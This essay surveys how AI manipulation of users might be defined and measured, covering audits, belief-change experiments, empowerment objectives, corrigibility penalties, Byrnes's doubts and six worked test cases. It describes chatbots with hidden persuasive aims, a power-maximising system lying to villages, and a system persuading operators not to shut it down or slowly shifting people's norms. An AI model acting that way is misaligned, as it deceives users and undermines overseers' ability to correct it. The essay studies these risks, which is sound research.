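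Other choices in the audit's design also affected the pass rate. With GPT-5.5 as the system and the judge, the rate rose from 82% to over 90% when GPT-5.5 also played the user, and it rose by a similar amount when the judge required unambiguous evidence. Both increases were larger than the ordinary variation between runs, since repeating the whole audit unchanged gave rates from 82% to 87%.

Fogliato and colleagues conclude that a comparison between systems deserves little confidence unless it holds under reasonable changes of this kind. By that standard, CogManip's ranking of 13 models is provisional, because it uses only one judge and one simulated user. Manipulation is probably harder to grade consistently than deception, because a judge can check a citation against a record but has no such record for a guilt trip.

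Clear criteria make an audit easier to repeat and to dispute. They can't show that the criteria capture the right thing.

### Measuring the change in belief instead

Text is hard to grade, so another option is to measure its effects on people. *The Hidden Puppet Master* did both. In the study, 1,035 people in Britain and the United States discussed an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, with GPT-4o. In some conditions the chatbot had a hidden aim, which could be harmful (selling risky investments, for example) or in the user's interest. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

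Participants moved by an average of about 16 points in one direction or the other. The researchers then graded the conversations using the instructions from four earlier detection methods, again with GPT-4o as the judge, and compared the grades with the size of each participant's change.

| What the judge graded | Correlation with the size of the belief change |
|---|---|
| Overall persuasiveness, 1 to 5 | 0.137 |
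| Any unethical persuasion strategy | −0.023 |
| Truthfulness | 0.004 |
| Manipulation, by a method designed for courtrooms | 0.039 |
| Mental manipulation, by a method designed for film dialogue | −0.022 |

Only the general persuasiveness rating had a statistically significant correlation, and it was weak. The researchers say that these methods classify language and don't predict behaviour. Google DeepMind similarly found that propensity does not always predict efficacy, although some individual tactics in its study were associated with more or less change.

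The comparison is a little unfair to the detectors because it uses the size of the change and ignores its direction. Someone who distrusted the chatbot and moved 20 points away from its position counts the same as someone who moved 20 points towards it. A detector that correctly identified manipulation would look useless if manipulation persuaded some people and repelled others.

The researchers also asked four language models to read each conversation and predict the person's final rating. The predictions had correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 with the actual changes, much higher than the detectors' correlations. But the best model's typical error was about 20 points, compared with about 22 for guessing the average change for everyone, so a company couldn't use such predictions to say which users a chatbot had influenced. Adding the person's age, personality and other details made little difference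 for most of the models.

Participants gave their final rating immediately after the conversation, so the changes may not have lasted. The chatbot's aim was sometimes benign, so a large change could be good or bad for the person. Belief change is closest to the neutral notion of influence, and measuring manipulation requires something more.

### From a tactic, or a changed mind, to manipulation

Flagging a tactic in a transcript can be a false alarm because the same words may be manipulative or helpful depending on facts outside the conversation. Suppose a chatbot tells a student that her scholarship application closes at midnight and that she will lose the money if she waits. If the deadline is real, the warning is helpful. But Google DeepMind's definition of false urgency covers pressuring someone to act by emphasising a limited timeframe and doesn't require the urgency to be false, so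 a judge that applied it literally could flag the honest warning.

Grading transcripts for a fixed list of tactics can also miss manipulation that isn't on the list. The bookshop assistant that mentioned drawbacks only for rival books would use none of Google DeepMind's eight tactics, even though the broader definition could cover it. A developer could add "one-sided caveats" to the list, but a judge would then need to know the favoured book's drawbacks, which the transcript leaves out.

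Measuring manipulation by belief change produces a false positive whenever someone learns something. Suppose a saver thinks that a fund tracking 500 companies is as risky as a single share. A chatbot explains diversification accurately, and she raises her allocation to the fund from 30% to 70%. Google DeepMind's scoring would count this as a flipped belief, just as it would if the chatbot had frightened her into the change.

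The opposite error, missing influence that keeps a belief in place, is easier to overlook because the person's score doesn't change. Suppose a man who opposes a policy is at 20 on the scale and is starting to doubt his view after reading some good reporting. A chatbot persuades him that the newspapers are all lying, and he stays at 20. A before-and-after measure records no influence. A control group could reveal the effect if similar people who kept reading without the chatbot moved to 40. Flip cards that argue for only one side can't provide that comparison.

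Requiring both a tactic and a change in belief would remove some false alarms, but it would miss the bookshop assistant and the man who stayed at 20. It would also exclude failed attempts, which are manipulation under Google DeepMind's definition. A more promising experiment would add a group that talks to a chatbot arguing openly and accurately for the same position. If the covert chatbot changed more minds than the honest one, the difference would be a better estimate of what manipulation adds. Even then, a chatbot could manipulate people and still change fewer minds than an honest one.

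## Objectives meant to preserve human agency

A developer could give a system a goal that manipulation would undermine, such as leaving people with as much control over their lives as possible, instead of training it not to manipulate them. The developer would then not have to list forbidden tactics or grade borderline replies. Several proposals of this kind measure control in bits, the unit of information.

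### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined empowerment in 2005 as the maximum information that an agent's actions can carry about future states of the world. In symbols,

E = max_p(a) I(A; S′)

A is a person's action and S′ is the state of the world that follows. I is the mutual information between them, which measures how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the state. The maximum is over every way she could choose her actions.

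Suppose the bookshop's customer can order any of four novels and always receives the one she orders. Four distinct outcomes give her log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If two of the novels sell out, she has 1 bit. If the shop ignores her order and sends a random book, she has 0 bits.

Now suppose the assistant talks her into wanting only the most profitable novel. Her empowerment stays at 2 bits because she could still order any of the four. Empowerment falls when someone takes her options away, but not when someone changes which option she wants. Some coercion doesn't lower it either. If the assistant threatens to cancel her discount unless she buys a particular novel, she still has 2 bits because the other three are still for sale.

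### Helping someone without knowing her goal

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of empowerment to train assistants. The usual approach is to infer what a person wants and then help her get it, which goes wrong if the inference is wrong. The paper's assistant instead tries to increase the influence of her actions, whatever her goal is.

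Effective empowerment adds up the mutual information between a person's actions and later states over time, giving less weight to the distant future. It uses the person's actual behaviour rather than the behaviour that would give the highest value, which makes it easier to estimate because the assistant can only observe what the person does.

The change matters for manipulation, although the paper doesn't discuss this. If the customer used to order each of the four novels equally often, her orders carried 2 bits. Once the assistant has talked her into always ordering the same one, they carry 0 bits, so effective empowerment falls while the original measure stays the same. But effective empowerment would fall just as far if she had tried all four and discovered a favourite. An assistant could also raise it by confusing a customer who knew what she wanted until she ordered at random.

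Myers and colleagues do prove a link between effective empowerment and getting what one wants. If the assistant is far-sighted enough, then

√E ≤ (β/e) · J

where E is now effective empowerment, β is how reliably the person pursues her goals, e is about 2.718, and J is the average reward she obtains. High empowerment therefore guarantees her a certain average reward. The proof assumes that every state is reachable and that her possible goals are spread evenly over all the states. Since J is an average over those goals, the guarantee has no bearing on whether she keeps the goal she started with.

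To estimate the measure, neural networks learn how much more likely each future state becomes once the person's action is known. The assistant's reward is high when the action makes a large difference to these likelihoods. The researchers first tested this in a grid where a simulated person tries to reach a goal and the assistant can move blocks. With two blocks, the method eventually did about as well as an older one that estimates empowerment from the variety of states reached by random actions. With more blocks, it did much better than the older method, which did worse than an assistant acting at random.

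They then used Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a simulated cook trained to imitate recorded play. Higher scores are better.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the cook's reward | Older empowerment method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

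In one example, the assistant waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to the same pot, even though a second pot was nearly full. It did so because this gave the cook's action more effect.

These are good results for an assistant that never learns what the cook is trying to do. They aren't evidence about manipulation, because the assistant couldn't talk and no real people took part. Myers and colleagues also warn that maximising empowerment can conflict with what people want. An assistant that counted only options might try to stop a couple from having a child, because they would then have fewer choices of holiday.

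*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) extends the objective to agents built on language models. The agent is meant to complete the obvious, general parts of a task without trying to fit its help to a set of preferences. Ordinary training may not protect people's agency. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) tested preference models, which developers use in training chatbots to predict which replies people will like. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies and generated several replies to each. The preference model sometimes ranked a potentially disempowering reply above a better one. The paper suggests making empowerment part of the training signal. In a conversation, though, much of the danger comes from changes in what the person wants, which the original definition of empowerment ignores.

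### Counting the goals a person could reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals. Their measure is

W = log₂ Σ_g V(g)^ζ

where V(g) is the probability that a person would achieve goal g if she had it, and ζ (zeta) is a number above 1 that rewards reliability. Someone who can choose among k goals and be certain of achieving any of them has log₂ k bits. With ζ at 2, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, which offers four outcomes at 50% each, is worth log₂(4 × ¼) = 0.

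Unlike the 2005 definition, this one allows for human error. A system that maximised the 2005 measure would offer as many options as possible. People choose less accurately from long menus, so Heitzig and Potham's system would offer about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, where β measures how reliably someone chooses. If β and ζ are both 2, that is about six options.

The objective also limits how far the system can trade one person's power for another's. In the recommended version, a person with W bits of power contributes −2^(−W) to the total. Two people with 1 bit each contribute −½ − ½ = −1. If one loses her bit, she alone contributes −1, and because the other's contribution is always below zero, no gain in his power can make up for her loss.

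Heitzig and Potham tested the objective in a small grid world. A simulated human was behind a locked door that only the robot could open, and the robot didn't know where the human wanted to go. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that a system can learn to help someone without guessing their goal, at least when almost any goal requires the same door to be open.

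*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a similar objective from a list of desirable properties, without a new experiment. One of its small models shows why such a system would ask people to confirm orders. Suppose a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and each step of delay reduces the value of success to her by 1%. If the system obeys at once, her score is about 0.89 out of 1. Asking for one confirmation raises it to 0.96, and asking for a second lowers it slightly.

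Despite these cautious habits, the objective can reward deception. Both papers acknowledge that the system might give people false beliefs about each other if accurate beliefs would leave them less able to achieve their goals. For example, two villages that share a lake might each plan to overfish because each expects the other to. If the system falsely tells each village that the other has agreed to a limit, both hold back, the fish survive, and everyone has more options next year. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for any gap between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the system predicts. That would discourage this lie, but not lies about other things, such as the state of the lake.

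Like empowerment, the measure also fails to detect manipulation that changes a person's goals. It sums over all the goals a person might have, so swapping one for another leaves the total unchanged. It improves on empowerment in that it would fall if a trick made the person worse at pursuing goals in general, but a skilful manipulator needn't do that.

The 2026 paper suggests a compromise in which the system gradually learns a person's actual goals and gives likelier goals more weight. This seems to create a new incentive to manipulate. Suppose a woman wants to be a novelist and has a 10% chance of succeeding, but would certainly succeed as a proofreader. If the system puts all the weight on her actual ambition, her power is log₂ 0.1² ≈ −6.6 bits. If it talks her into wanting to be a proofreader, her power rises to 0 bits. Ignoring her actual goals removes this incentive, but then the system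 loses nothing by changing them.

### Keeping choices dependent on prior preferences

Under another proposal, made in an online discussion, a system manipulates a person if it steers her to the same choice whatever she wanted before the system got involved. The proposer's example is someone who asks an AI for help choosing shoes and would end up with a blue pair regardless of her taste.

Suppose half of a shop's customers arrive wanting red shoes and half wanting blue. The mutual information between the colour they wanted and the colour they bought measures how much of their prior preference was preserved.

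| What the assistant does | Wanted red | Wanted blue | Information preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells customers what they ask for | Buys red | Buys blue | 1 bit |
| Talks half of the red-lovers into blue | Buys red or blue | Buys blue | 0.31 bits |
| Talks everyone into blue | Buys blue | Buys blue | 0 bits |
| Truthfully warns that the red pair is unsafe | Buys blue | Buys blue | 0 bits |
| Gives everyone the colour they didn't want | Buys blue | Buys red | 1 bit |

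Unlike empowerment, mutual information falls to zero when the assistant talks everyone into the same choice, even though both pairs are still available. But an honest warning scores the same as the sales pitch, and perverse service scores the same as obedience, because mutual information measures only how much the purchase depends on the preference, not whether it satisfies that preference. A designer could fix the last row by also requiring the purchase to match the preference.

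The warning is a harder case. Most customers presumably wanted shoes that were safe as well as red, but someone who wanted a red pair only to hang on a wall could ignore the warning and buy the shoes. If the test varied customers' reasons for buying as well as their favourite colour, the warning, unlike the sales pitch, would preserve some information. Someone must then decide which preferences to vary, much as the designer of an influence diagram must decide which nodes to draw.

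A single sale also can't show whether an assistant is manipulative, because a customer who wanted blue would buy blue from either assistant. The tester has to know what she would have done with different preferences, and a critic in the same discussion objected that a capable system could manipulate people's judgement about that too. The proposer replied that the idea was meant to help people think more clearly about manipulation, not to provide a definition that would withstand a powerful optimiser. That seems right. It would be a good first check on a shopping assistant, with a person investigating the low scores.

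### Penalising all changes to values

Max Harms proposed a blunter rule in "Formal Faux Corrigibility" (2024). A corrigible system is one that lets its operators correct it or shut it down. A system could prevent this by disabling its off switch, or by persuading the operators that they don't want to use it. Harms wanted to rule out such persuasion but didn't know how to define the difference between manipulation and good counsel.

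As a stopgap, he penalises both. The rule compares a person's values with those she would have if the system did nothing, and lowers the system's score for any difference. He admits that this discourages the system from helping people change in ways they would welcome on reflection. Even a conversation about the history of philosophy could lower its score.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks the drawback is even greater, because plain facts can change what people want. Harms replied that his rule covers only terminal values, the things people want for their own sake. Under it, a system may tell someone that a shop is closed, which changes her plans for the afternoon but not what she ultimately cares about. But he wants the rule to stop a system from warping her values with a series of carefully chosen facts.

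The distinction correctly exempts a warning about the red shoes from the penalty, because the warning changes what a customer buys but not her wish to avoid injury. Unfortunately, a sales pitch that only slants the comparison doesn't change her terminal values either, so it would also escape the penalty. The rule protects people from a system that changes their terminal values, which is the concern raised in Harms, but ordinary commercial manipulation would need a different rule.

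It also requires the system to distinguish terminal values from plans and beliefs, and it has the usual problems of a do-nothing baseline. Like unambiguous desirability, it rules out some good influence in order to protect against bad influence.

### Influence that gets past a boundary

A boundary-based account focuses on how an influence enters a person. It draws on work by the researcher Andrew Critch, who models the boundary between an agent and its environment with a Markov blanket, a set of variables through which all influence between the two must pass. The standard example is a bacterium's membrane. The bacterium controls which chemicals enter through the membrane's channels, but a needle that pierces the membrane bypasses that control.

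For a person, the boundary includes her skin and senses and, on some versions, the way she interprets what she perceives. Critch's measure of infiltration is based on

I(V′, A′; E | V, A, P)

V is the person's inner state, A is the part of the boundary through which she acts, P is the part through which she perceives, and E is the environment. V′ and A′ are the next values of V and A. The quantity measures how much information the environment carries about her next state and actions beyond what her current state and perceptions carry. It is zero if everything that affects her arrives through perception.

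An electrode in the brain would clearly count as infiltration. Speech is harder to classify because every message reaches a person through her eyes or ears. If the boundary consists of her senses, a lie and an honest explanation both score zero for infiltration. To separate them, the boundary would have to include her judgement, so that an influence is permitted only if she has had a chance to assess it. This is reasonable, but the mathematics doesn't determine where judgement begins. It also brings the account close to the theory that manipulation bypasses reason, which has trouble accounting for guilt trips.

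The boundary model accounts fairly well for what its advocate calls "irresistible" manipulation, but most of the manipulation that worries regulators is resistible.

### Byrnes's argument that there may be no exact definition

Byrnes argued in 2026 that these failures may have a common cause. He works on the safety of possible future systems with motivations loosely modelled on those of the human brain, and he wanted a definition of manipulation precise enough to build into them. After reviewing the main candidates, he suspected that no such definition exists, or at least none useful for his problem.

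Byrnes argues that because human goals are unsettled and open to influence, an instruction to help people achieve their goals is incomplete until someone specifies which ways of changing those goals are acceptable. People seem to judge this intuitively, so he asks how that intuition works.

He thinks people trace an action back to the will that started it. Suppose Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does, and Ahmed presses it. The press seems to originate in Bob's will, with Ahmed as his instrument. If Bob had told him the truth, the press would seem to originate with Ahmed.

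This works only if the will is an uncaused source of action, which is how the ordinary concept treats it, according to Byrnes. But Ahmed's decision has causes in his biology, his upbringing and what people have told him, and so does Bob's. When every step leading to an action has a cause, there is no natural point at which to say that the action became Ahmed's own.

People also tend to call an influence "counsel" if they approve of it and "manipulation" if they don't. Byrnes points out that skilled persuaders describe what they do as inspiration or leadership, and he expects an AI system could do the same. A system with a long-term goal and a rule against manipulation might gradually shift people's norms towards its goal while classifying each step as helpful advice.

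He also expects the problem to get worse as systems improve. The better a system predicts how a person will respond to each sentence, the less it needs the concept of her will as an independent source of action. A rule that depends on that concept might then stop constraining the system.

### Should the system care what people conclude?

In one alternative, the system would tell people what they need to know but would be indifferent to what they end up wanting. Byrnes takes this idea particularly seriously because it fits the ordinary concept so well. A related version, which resembles path-specific objectives, lets the system model how its actions affect people's decisions but forbids it to choose actions because of those effects.

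The usual illustration is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 decided not to pass on a satellite warning of an American missile attack. In the example, an AI cook knows that a certain breakfast would make him less likely to report the warning. The rule allows the cook to serve that breakfast because he likes it, but not because of how it will affect his decision. This clearly separates service from manipulation, even when the breakfast is identical. The rule would also forbid the cook from choosing a breakfast to prevent a nuclear war, which not everyone will accept.

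Byrnes objects that an indifferent system would produce useless or incomprehensible explanations. He wants future AI systems to work out difficult truths, especially about AI safety, and make people understand them. A good explainer notices where the listener is confused and tries another approach, so it has to care what the listener ends up believing. Beliefs and desires are so entangled that steering one usually affects the other.

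This objection is strong against complete indifference but weaker against partial limits, which another participant in the discussion proposed. Under such limits, a system could optimise people's beliefs only in permitted, mostly short-term ways that depend on the situation. For example, a tutor could try to get a pupil to understand the proof she asked about, with a test to measure whether she does, but gain nothing from her later opinions about politics or the tutoring company. Something similar might work for an assistant that explains a policy, if its reward depended on whether the user could state the best arguments on each side and not on which side she chose.

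Limits of this kind don't settle what the system should try to make people understand. Someone who sincerely believes a conspiracy theory can look much like a good teacher. He notices when the listener is confused, changes his approach and wants the listener to see the truth, but he is wrong. A developer can check a proof for errors far more easily than a forecast of what advanced AI will do.

### Control without free will, and human judgement

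Another answer to Byrnes is that useful ideas of agency don't need an uncaused will. A thermostat controls a room's temperature because it acts to reduce the gap between the actual temperature and the set one. This relationship is precise, and it holds even though an engineer caused the thermostat to work that way. Similarly, one can describe Bob's lie entirely in causal terms: he gave Ahmed a false belief, and Ahmed acted on it in a way that served Bob's preferences at the expense of Ahmed's.

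Byrnes accepts that an incoherent everyday concept can have a well-defined counterpart that shares many of its features, and sees no point in arguing over which of the two deserves the name. This is a considerable concession for anyone who needs a definition for a particular purpose. The incentive and intent tests that researchers apply to recommender systems are counterparts of this kind, and none of them relies on free will.

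But a precise account of control doesn't specify which changes to a person's goals are legitimate. If a system brainwashed someone into wanting to make as many paperclips as possible, she might pursue that goal skillfully and count as an excellent controller of paperclips. Byrnes's argument is therefore a stronger objection to definitions that depend on which changes in goals are legitimate than to those that concern false beliefs or the system's own incentives.

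Some of his critics would leave the borderline cases to people. They think that even if there is no sharp line between counsel and manipulation, human judges can tell the two apart well enough to produce a future that people are happy with. A developer could also ban the extreme practices without settling the rest, as people already do with many vague concepts.

Byrnes worries that a capable system could gradually change the judges and the culture that shapes their judgement. Asking them before the influence happens helps, but it doesn't protect against slow change over many years. A more immediate problem is that people disagree about borderline replies, as they did in Google DeepMind's study. A developer who relied on human judgement would need a rule for these cases, such as treating a reply as manipulative if a sizeable minority objects to it.

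Byrnes gives convincing reasons to doubt that a definition would still hold if an AI system far more capable than people were searching for ways around it. His argument carries less weight for a shopping assistant, because the company that sells it can ask people to review its transcripts and correct the rule when the assistant finds a loophole.

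## The definitions applied to the same test cases

A company that reviews its assistant's transcripts has to tell the reviewers what to look for, and they would flag different conversations under different definitions of manipulation. Reducing each definition to a single test makes comparison easier.

| Definition | A system manipulates someone if |
|---|---|
| Training incentive | it acts on an incentive from its training to change her |
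| As-if intent plus covertness | it acts as a planner aiming to change her would, and she is unaware of this |
| Bypassed reason | its influence goes around her reasoning or impairs it |
| Carelessness | it aims at an effect on her, and showing her reasons isn't why it uses that method |
| Baseline | she ends up with beliefs, tastes or choices that she wouldn't have had without it |
| Informed addressee | it leads her to a choice that she would rank lower if she were well informed |
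| EU prohibition | its manipulative or deceptive technique distorts her decision, and significant harm follows or is reasonably likely |

The incentive and baseline tests are blunt, but both have had supporters. Carroll and colleagues report that some researchers count all intentional influence as manipulative, even when it is harmless, and that one earlier paper counts any significant change in preference. The last row is a legal ban, which doesn't have to cover everything people call manipulation.

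### Six examples

- A maths tutor chooses the order of a pupil's exercises and earns reward when her test scores rise, so it gains by changing her beliefs about maths. This adapts an example from Carroll and colleagues.
- An untrained chatbot on a pensions website, its settings still random, happens to print a series of false and alarming sentences. A customer panics and sells his pension at a large loss. The idea of a random system that manipulates by luck is also theirs.
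- A health service's chatbot sends every smoker the same graphic photograph of diseased lungs. One man already knows the risks, but the picture horrifies him and he quits. The philosopher Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby discussed pictures like this in 2012.
- A lunch-ordering app earns reward when people order salads. It lists them first and announces that it does so because people tend to pick what they see first. A woman orders a salad. This is the familiar cafeteria nudge with a notice added.
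- A woman asks a general-purpose chatbot to get her running by whatever means work. One wet morning it tells her, with some exaggeration, that a single run will help her sleep all week, and she goes. Klenk mentions people who willingly adopt manipulative health assistants, and the exaggeration comes from Tarsney.
- A language model that earns reward when readers finish its books writes a novel, and a reader cries over a character's death. Kenton and colleagues list stories that play on emotions among the harmless things their definition covers.

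| Definition | Maths tutor | Untrained chatbot | Smoking photo | Announced nudge | Exercise request | Novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training incentive | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| As-if intent plus covertness | Depends how much she must know | No | No | No | Depends how much she must know | Depends how much she must know |
| Bypassed reason | No | Yes | Depends whether horror clouds his judgement | Depends whether she stops to think | Yes | Depends whether grief for an invented person is a fault |
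| Carelessness | Depends what the tests measure | No | Depends why the service chose it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends which order is neutral | Yes | Depends whether a passing mood counts |
| Informed addressee | No | Yes | No | Depends what she would choose on reflection | No | No |
| EU prohibition | No | Depends what precautions the company took | No | No | No | No |

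The invented details affect the verdicts. For instance, if training had selected the smoking photo because it made people quit, the incentive verdict would change to yes.

### The tutor and the untrained chatbot

The tutor counts as manipulative under the incentive definition but not under the informed-addressee test. It has an incentive to change pupils' beliefs and, as Carroll and colleagues point out, would be useless if it didn't act on that incentive. But a pupil who had every textbook and time to read them would endorse the answers she now gives, so she has no complaint under Tarsney's test. It is less clear whether the tutor is covert, because the pupil knows that it is teaching her maths but not why it puts fractions before decimals.

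Klenk suggests testing for carelessness by comparing what a system did with what it would have done if it had aimed to reveal reasons. A tutor rewarded for its pupils' understanding would probably set much the same exercises in both cases. If its tests rewarded memorised tricks, the exercises would differ, and the tutor would, strangely, count as manipulating its pupils by cramming them for an exam.

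The untrained chatbot harms the customer as a manipulator would, but it has no reward and no aim, and Klenk explicitly excludes purely accidental influence. One panicked customer isn't a pattern, so there is no as-if intent either. The informed-addressee test still counts the message as manipulation, because the customer would never have endorsed the sale. Under the EU prohibition, the verdict depends on the company's precautions, and a company that let an untrained model talk to pension customers would have trouble showing that it took any.

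Carroll and colleagues imagine a more realistic accident, in which a trained system tries a covert, harmful tactic while exploring. Its objective rewards the tactic, so the system has an incentive to use it, but it doesn't do so consistently. They think a definition that counted this as manipulation would be too broad, which is their main reason for wanting some notion of intent.

### The photograph and the nudge

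The photograph of diseased lungs is hard to classify under the view that manipulation bypasses reason, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. If bypassing reason means avoiding deliberation entirely, the photograph doesn't bypass it, but neither do most everyday manipulative tactics. If it means any non-rational influence, the photograph does bypass reason, but so does asking a bully to imagine being bullied. One could instead say that emotions can be rational, but then someone must decide which emotional appeals are acceptable, which is close to the original question of what counts as manipulation. Horror seems a fairly reasonable response to diseased lungs, unless it makes the smoker think he will die next week.

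The informed-addressee test is easier to apply here, because most smokers who had studied the evidence would endorse quitting. Tarsney writes mainly about statements but thinks much of his argument plausibly extends to systems that generate images.

Definitions based on covertness and carelessness classify the announced nudge differently. It isn't covert, because the notice explains the nudge's purpose and how it works, so nothing relevant is hidden from the woman. It is still careless, because the app places the salad where it will sell, and a salad's place on a list is no reason to eat it. Klenk thinks people can be fully aware that they are being manipulated. He borrows Anne Barnhill's example of an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies, even though buyers may know exactly what the smell is for. He also warns that if manipulation has to be hidden, the burden of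 preventing it shifts to the victims, who are expected to get better at spotting it. A company could then keep using the same nudge as long as it posted a notice.

The baseline test has a different difficulty because some dish has to come first, much as some organ-donation default has to be set. Some defenders of nudges conclude that deliberately choosing an order can't be manipulative if some order is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of a crowded subway car, where passengers can't help bumping into each other, but a man who exploits this to knock a rival for a job out of the door still does something wrong. The reply is convincing, but a tester still needs a way to choose between an alphabetical menu and a random one as the baseline for the salad menu.

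### The exercise request and the novel

The carelessness definition and the informed-addressee test give different verdicts on the woman who asked for a push. Tarsney wants to rule out paternalism, such as exaggerating the benefits of exercise. His definition rules this out for someone who, on reflection, would rather stay in bed. But this woman wants to run, so the exaggeration leads her to the choice she would endorse. It is therefore not manipulative about running, even though it is deceptive about sleep.

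The carelessness and bypassed-reason definitions more readily count the chatbot's behavior as manipulation. The chatbot would have made any claim that got her out of the door, which makes it careless about reasons. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* holds that deception always circumvents rational decision-making, so on that view deceiving her also bypasses her reason. Her request matters most for covertness. Carroll and colleagues say that people can meaningfully consent to influence, and they treat influence as persuasion if the person knows about it and agrees to it. She agreed to be pushed, but it is unclear whether "whatever means work" includes misleading her.

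A similar case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the request may excuse the manipulation but doesn't stop it from being manipulation. A woman has left an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, so a friend manipulates her into sticking to her decision. The friend may well be doing the right thing, but an honest method would be better if one were available. The same seems true of the chatbot, which could have tried reminding its user of her plans first.

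The encyclopedia suggests that playing on emotions in drama isn't wrong even to a small degree, so the novel involves no wrong that needs to be outweighed. If that's right, the carelessness definition can count the novel as manipulative without condemning it. Whether the novel's influence is covert depends on whether the reader only has to expect a sad story or must also know that the model earns reward when she stays up to finish it.

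### Cause, process and result

Nearly all the definitions compare what happened with something that didn't. They differ in what they compare.

| Definition | Mainly about | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Training incentive | Cause | The system's reward if its action hadn't changed her in this way |
| As-if intent plus covertness | Cause, and what she knows | What the system would do if the effect were already guaranteed |
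| Carelessness | Cause | What the system would do if it aimed to show her reasons |
| Bypassed reason | Process in the person | None, unless a standard of normal reasoning counts |
| Baseline | Result | Her beliefs, tastes and choices without the system |
| Informed addressee | Result | Her choice without the message, ranked by her informed self |
| EU prohibition | Process and result | The decision she would otherwise have made |

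Two testers could therefore both say that they measured influence against "what would otherwise have happened", even if one changed the system's reward and the other gave the user more information.

Counting only a yes against a no as disagreement, eight of the 21 pairs of definitions disagree on three of the six examples, and no pair disagrees on more. Six of those eight pair the incentive, carelessness or baseline definition with either the informed-addressee test or the EU prohibition. Those three definitions apply whether or not the person ends up worse off, while the informed-addressee test requires a choice that she would regard as worse and the EU prohibition requires significant harm. The other two pairs are the incentive definition with bypassed reason and the incentive definition with the baseline definition.

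The informed-addressee test and the EU prohibition never contradict each other on these test cases, partly because none of the cases involves a small harm. They would give different results for a bookshop assistant that steers a customer to a worse novel, because the customer would regret the choice but suffer no serious harm.

### A designer, a tester and a court

A designer who followed the incentive definition would stop rewarding the tutor for pupils' progress, whereas one who followed the informed-addressee test would keep the reward and check what pupils learned. The incentive and baseline definitions also disagree, because a system can change people without an incentive to do so. The smoking photo does this, and in Farquhar and colleagues' simulation, users still drifted after the incentive was gone.

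Designers also can't rely on a diagram alone to prove that an incentive is absent. *Discovering Agents* (2022) re-examines the proposal by Everitt and colleagues to reward a recommender for predicted clicks. Under one plausible interpretation of where the predictions come from, the paper's method produces a different causal graph, which casts doubt on the claim that the redesign is safe. *Discovering Agents* accepts that Everitt and colleagues probably had another procedure in mind, so a designer would have to check which procedure the engineers built.

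Testing for carelessness requires different evidence from applying the informed-addressee test. Wording alone won't reveal carelessness. Klenk notes that "you promised to give it to me!" could belong to a guilt trip or to an innocent conversation. The tester has to vary the situation, for example by giving the exercise chatbot an honest argument that would work just as well and seeing whether it still exaggerates. If the test concerns incentives, good behaviour does little to show that a system has no incentive to manipulate, since other incentives may be stronger for now, as Krueger and colleagues point out.

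The informed-addressee test requires people with time to read. Tarsney discusses a quicker substitute, proposed by Evans and colleagues in 2021, in which users ask the system whether a day of independent research would significantly change their minds. He finds it useful but insufficient, because people often can't question an advert, and they might trust a capable system so much that they don't think to ask. The exercise chatbot could pass this kind of test and fail the one for carelessness, so reporting only that it is "not manipulative" would mislead readers.

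Laws also differ on whether manipulation must be intentional. According to Carroll and colleagues, manipulating a financial market is an offence in the United States only if it is intentional, but Britain has no such requirement. A trading program that accidentally gave a false impression of demand could therefore break the rules in Britain but not in the United States. Most American law on deceptive trade practices doesn't require intent, though courts treat proof of it as important evidence.

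A court that used the baseline definition would have to rule against the tutor and the photograph. Existing law is far more tolerant, and Krook notes that it even lets parents manipulate children into eating vegetables by promising rewards. The untrained chatbot is the hardest of the six cases. Under a definition based on intent or carelessness, the man who lost his pension would have no claim of manipulation, although few people would want the company to escape liability. Looking at the company's precautions, as the European Commission does, seems most sensible, because the court wouldn't have to find a motive in random text.
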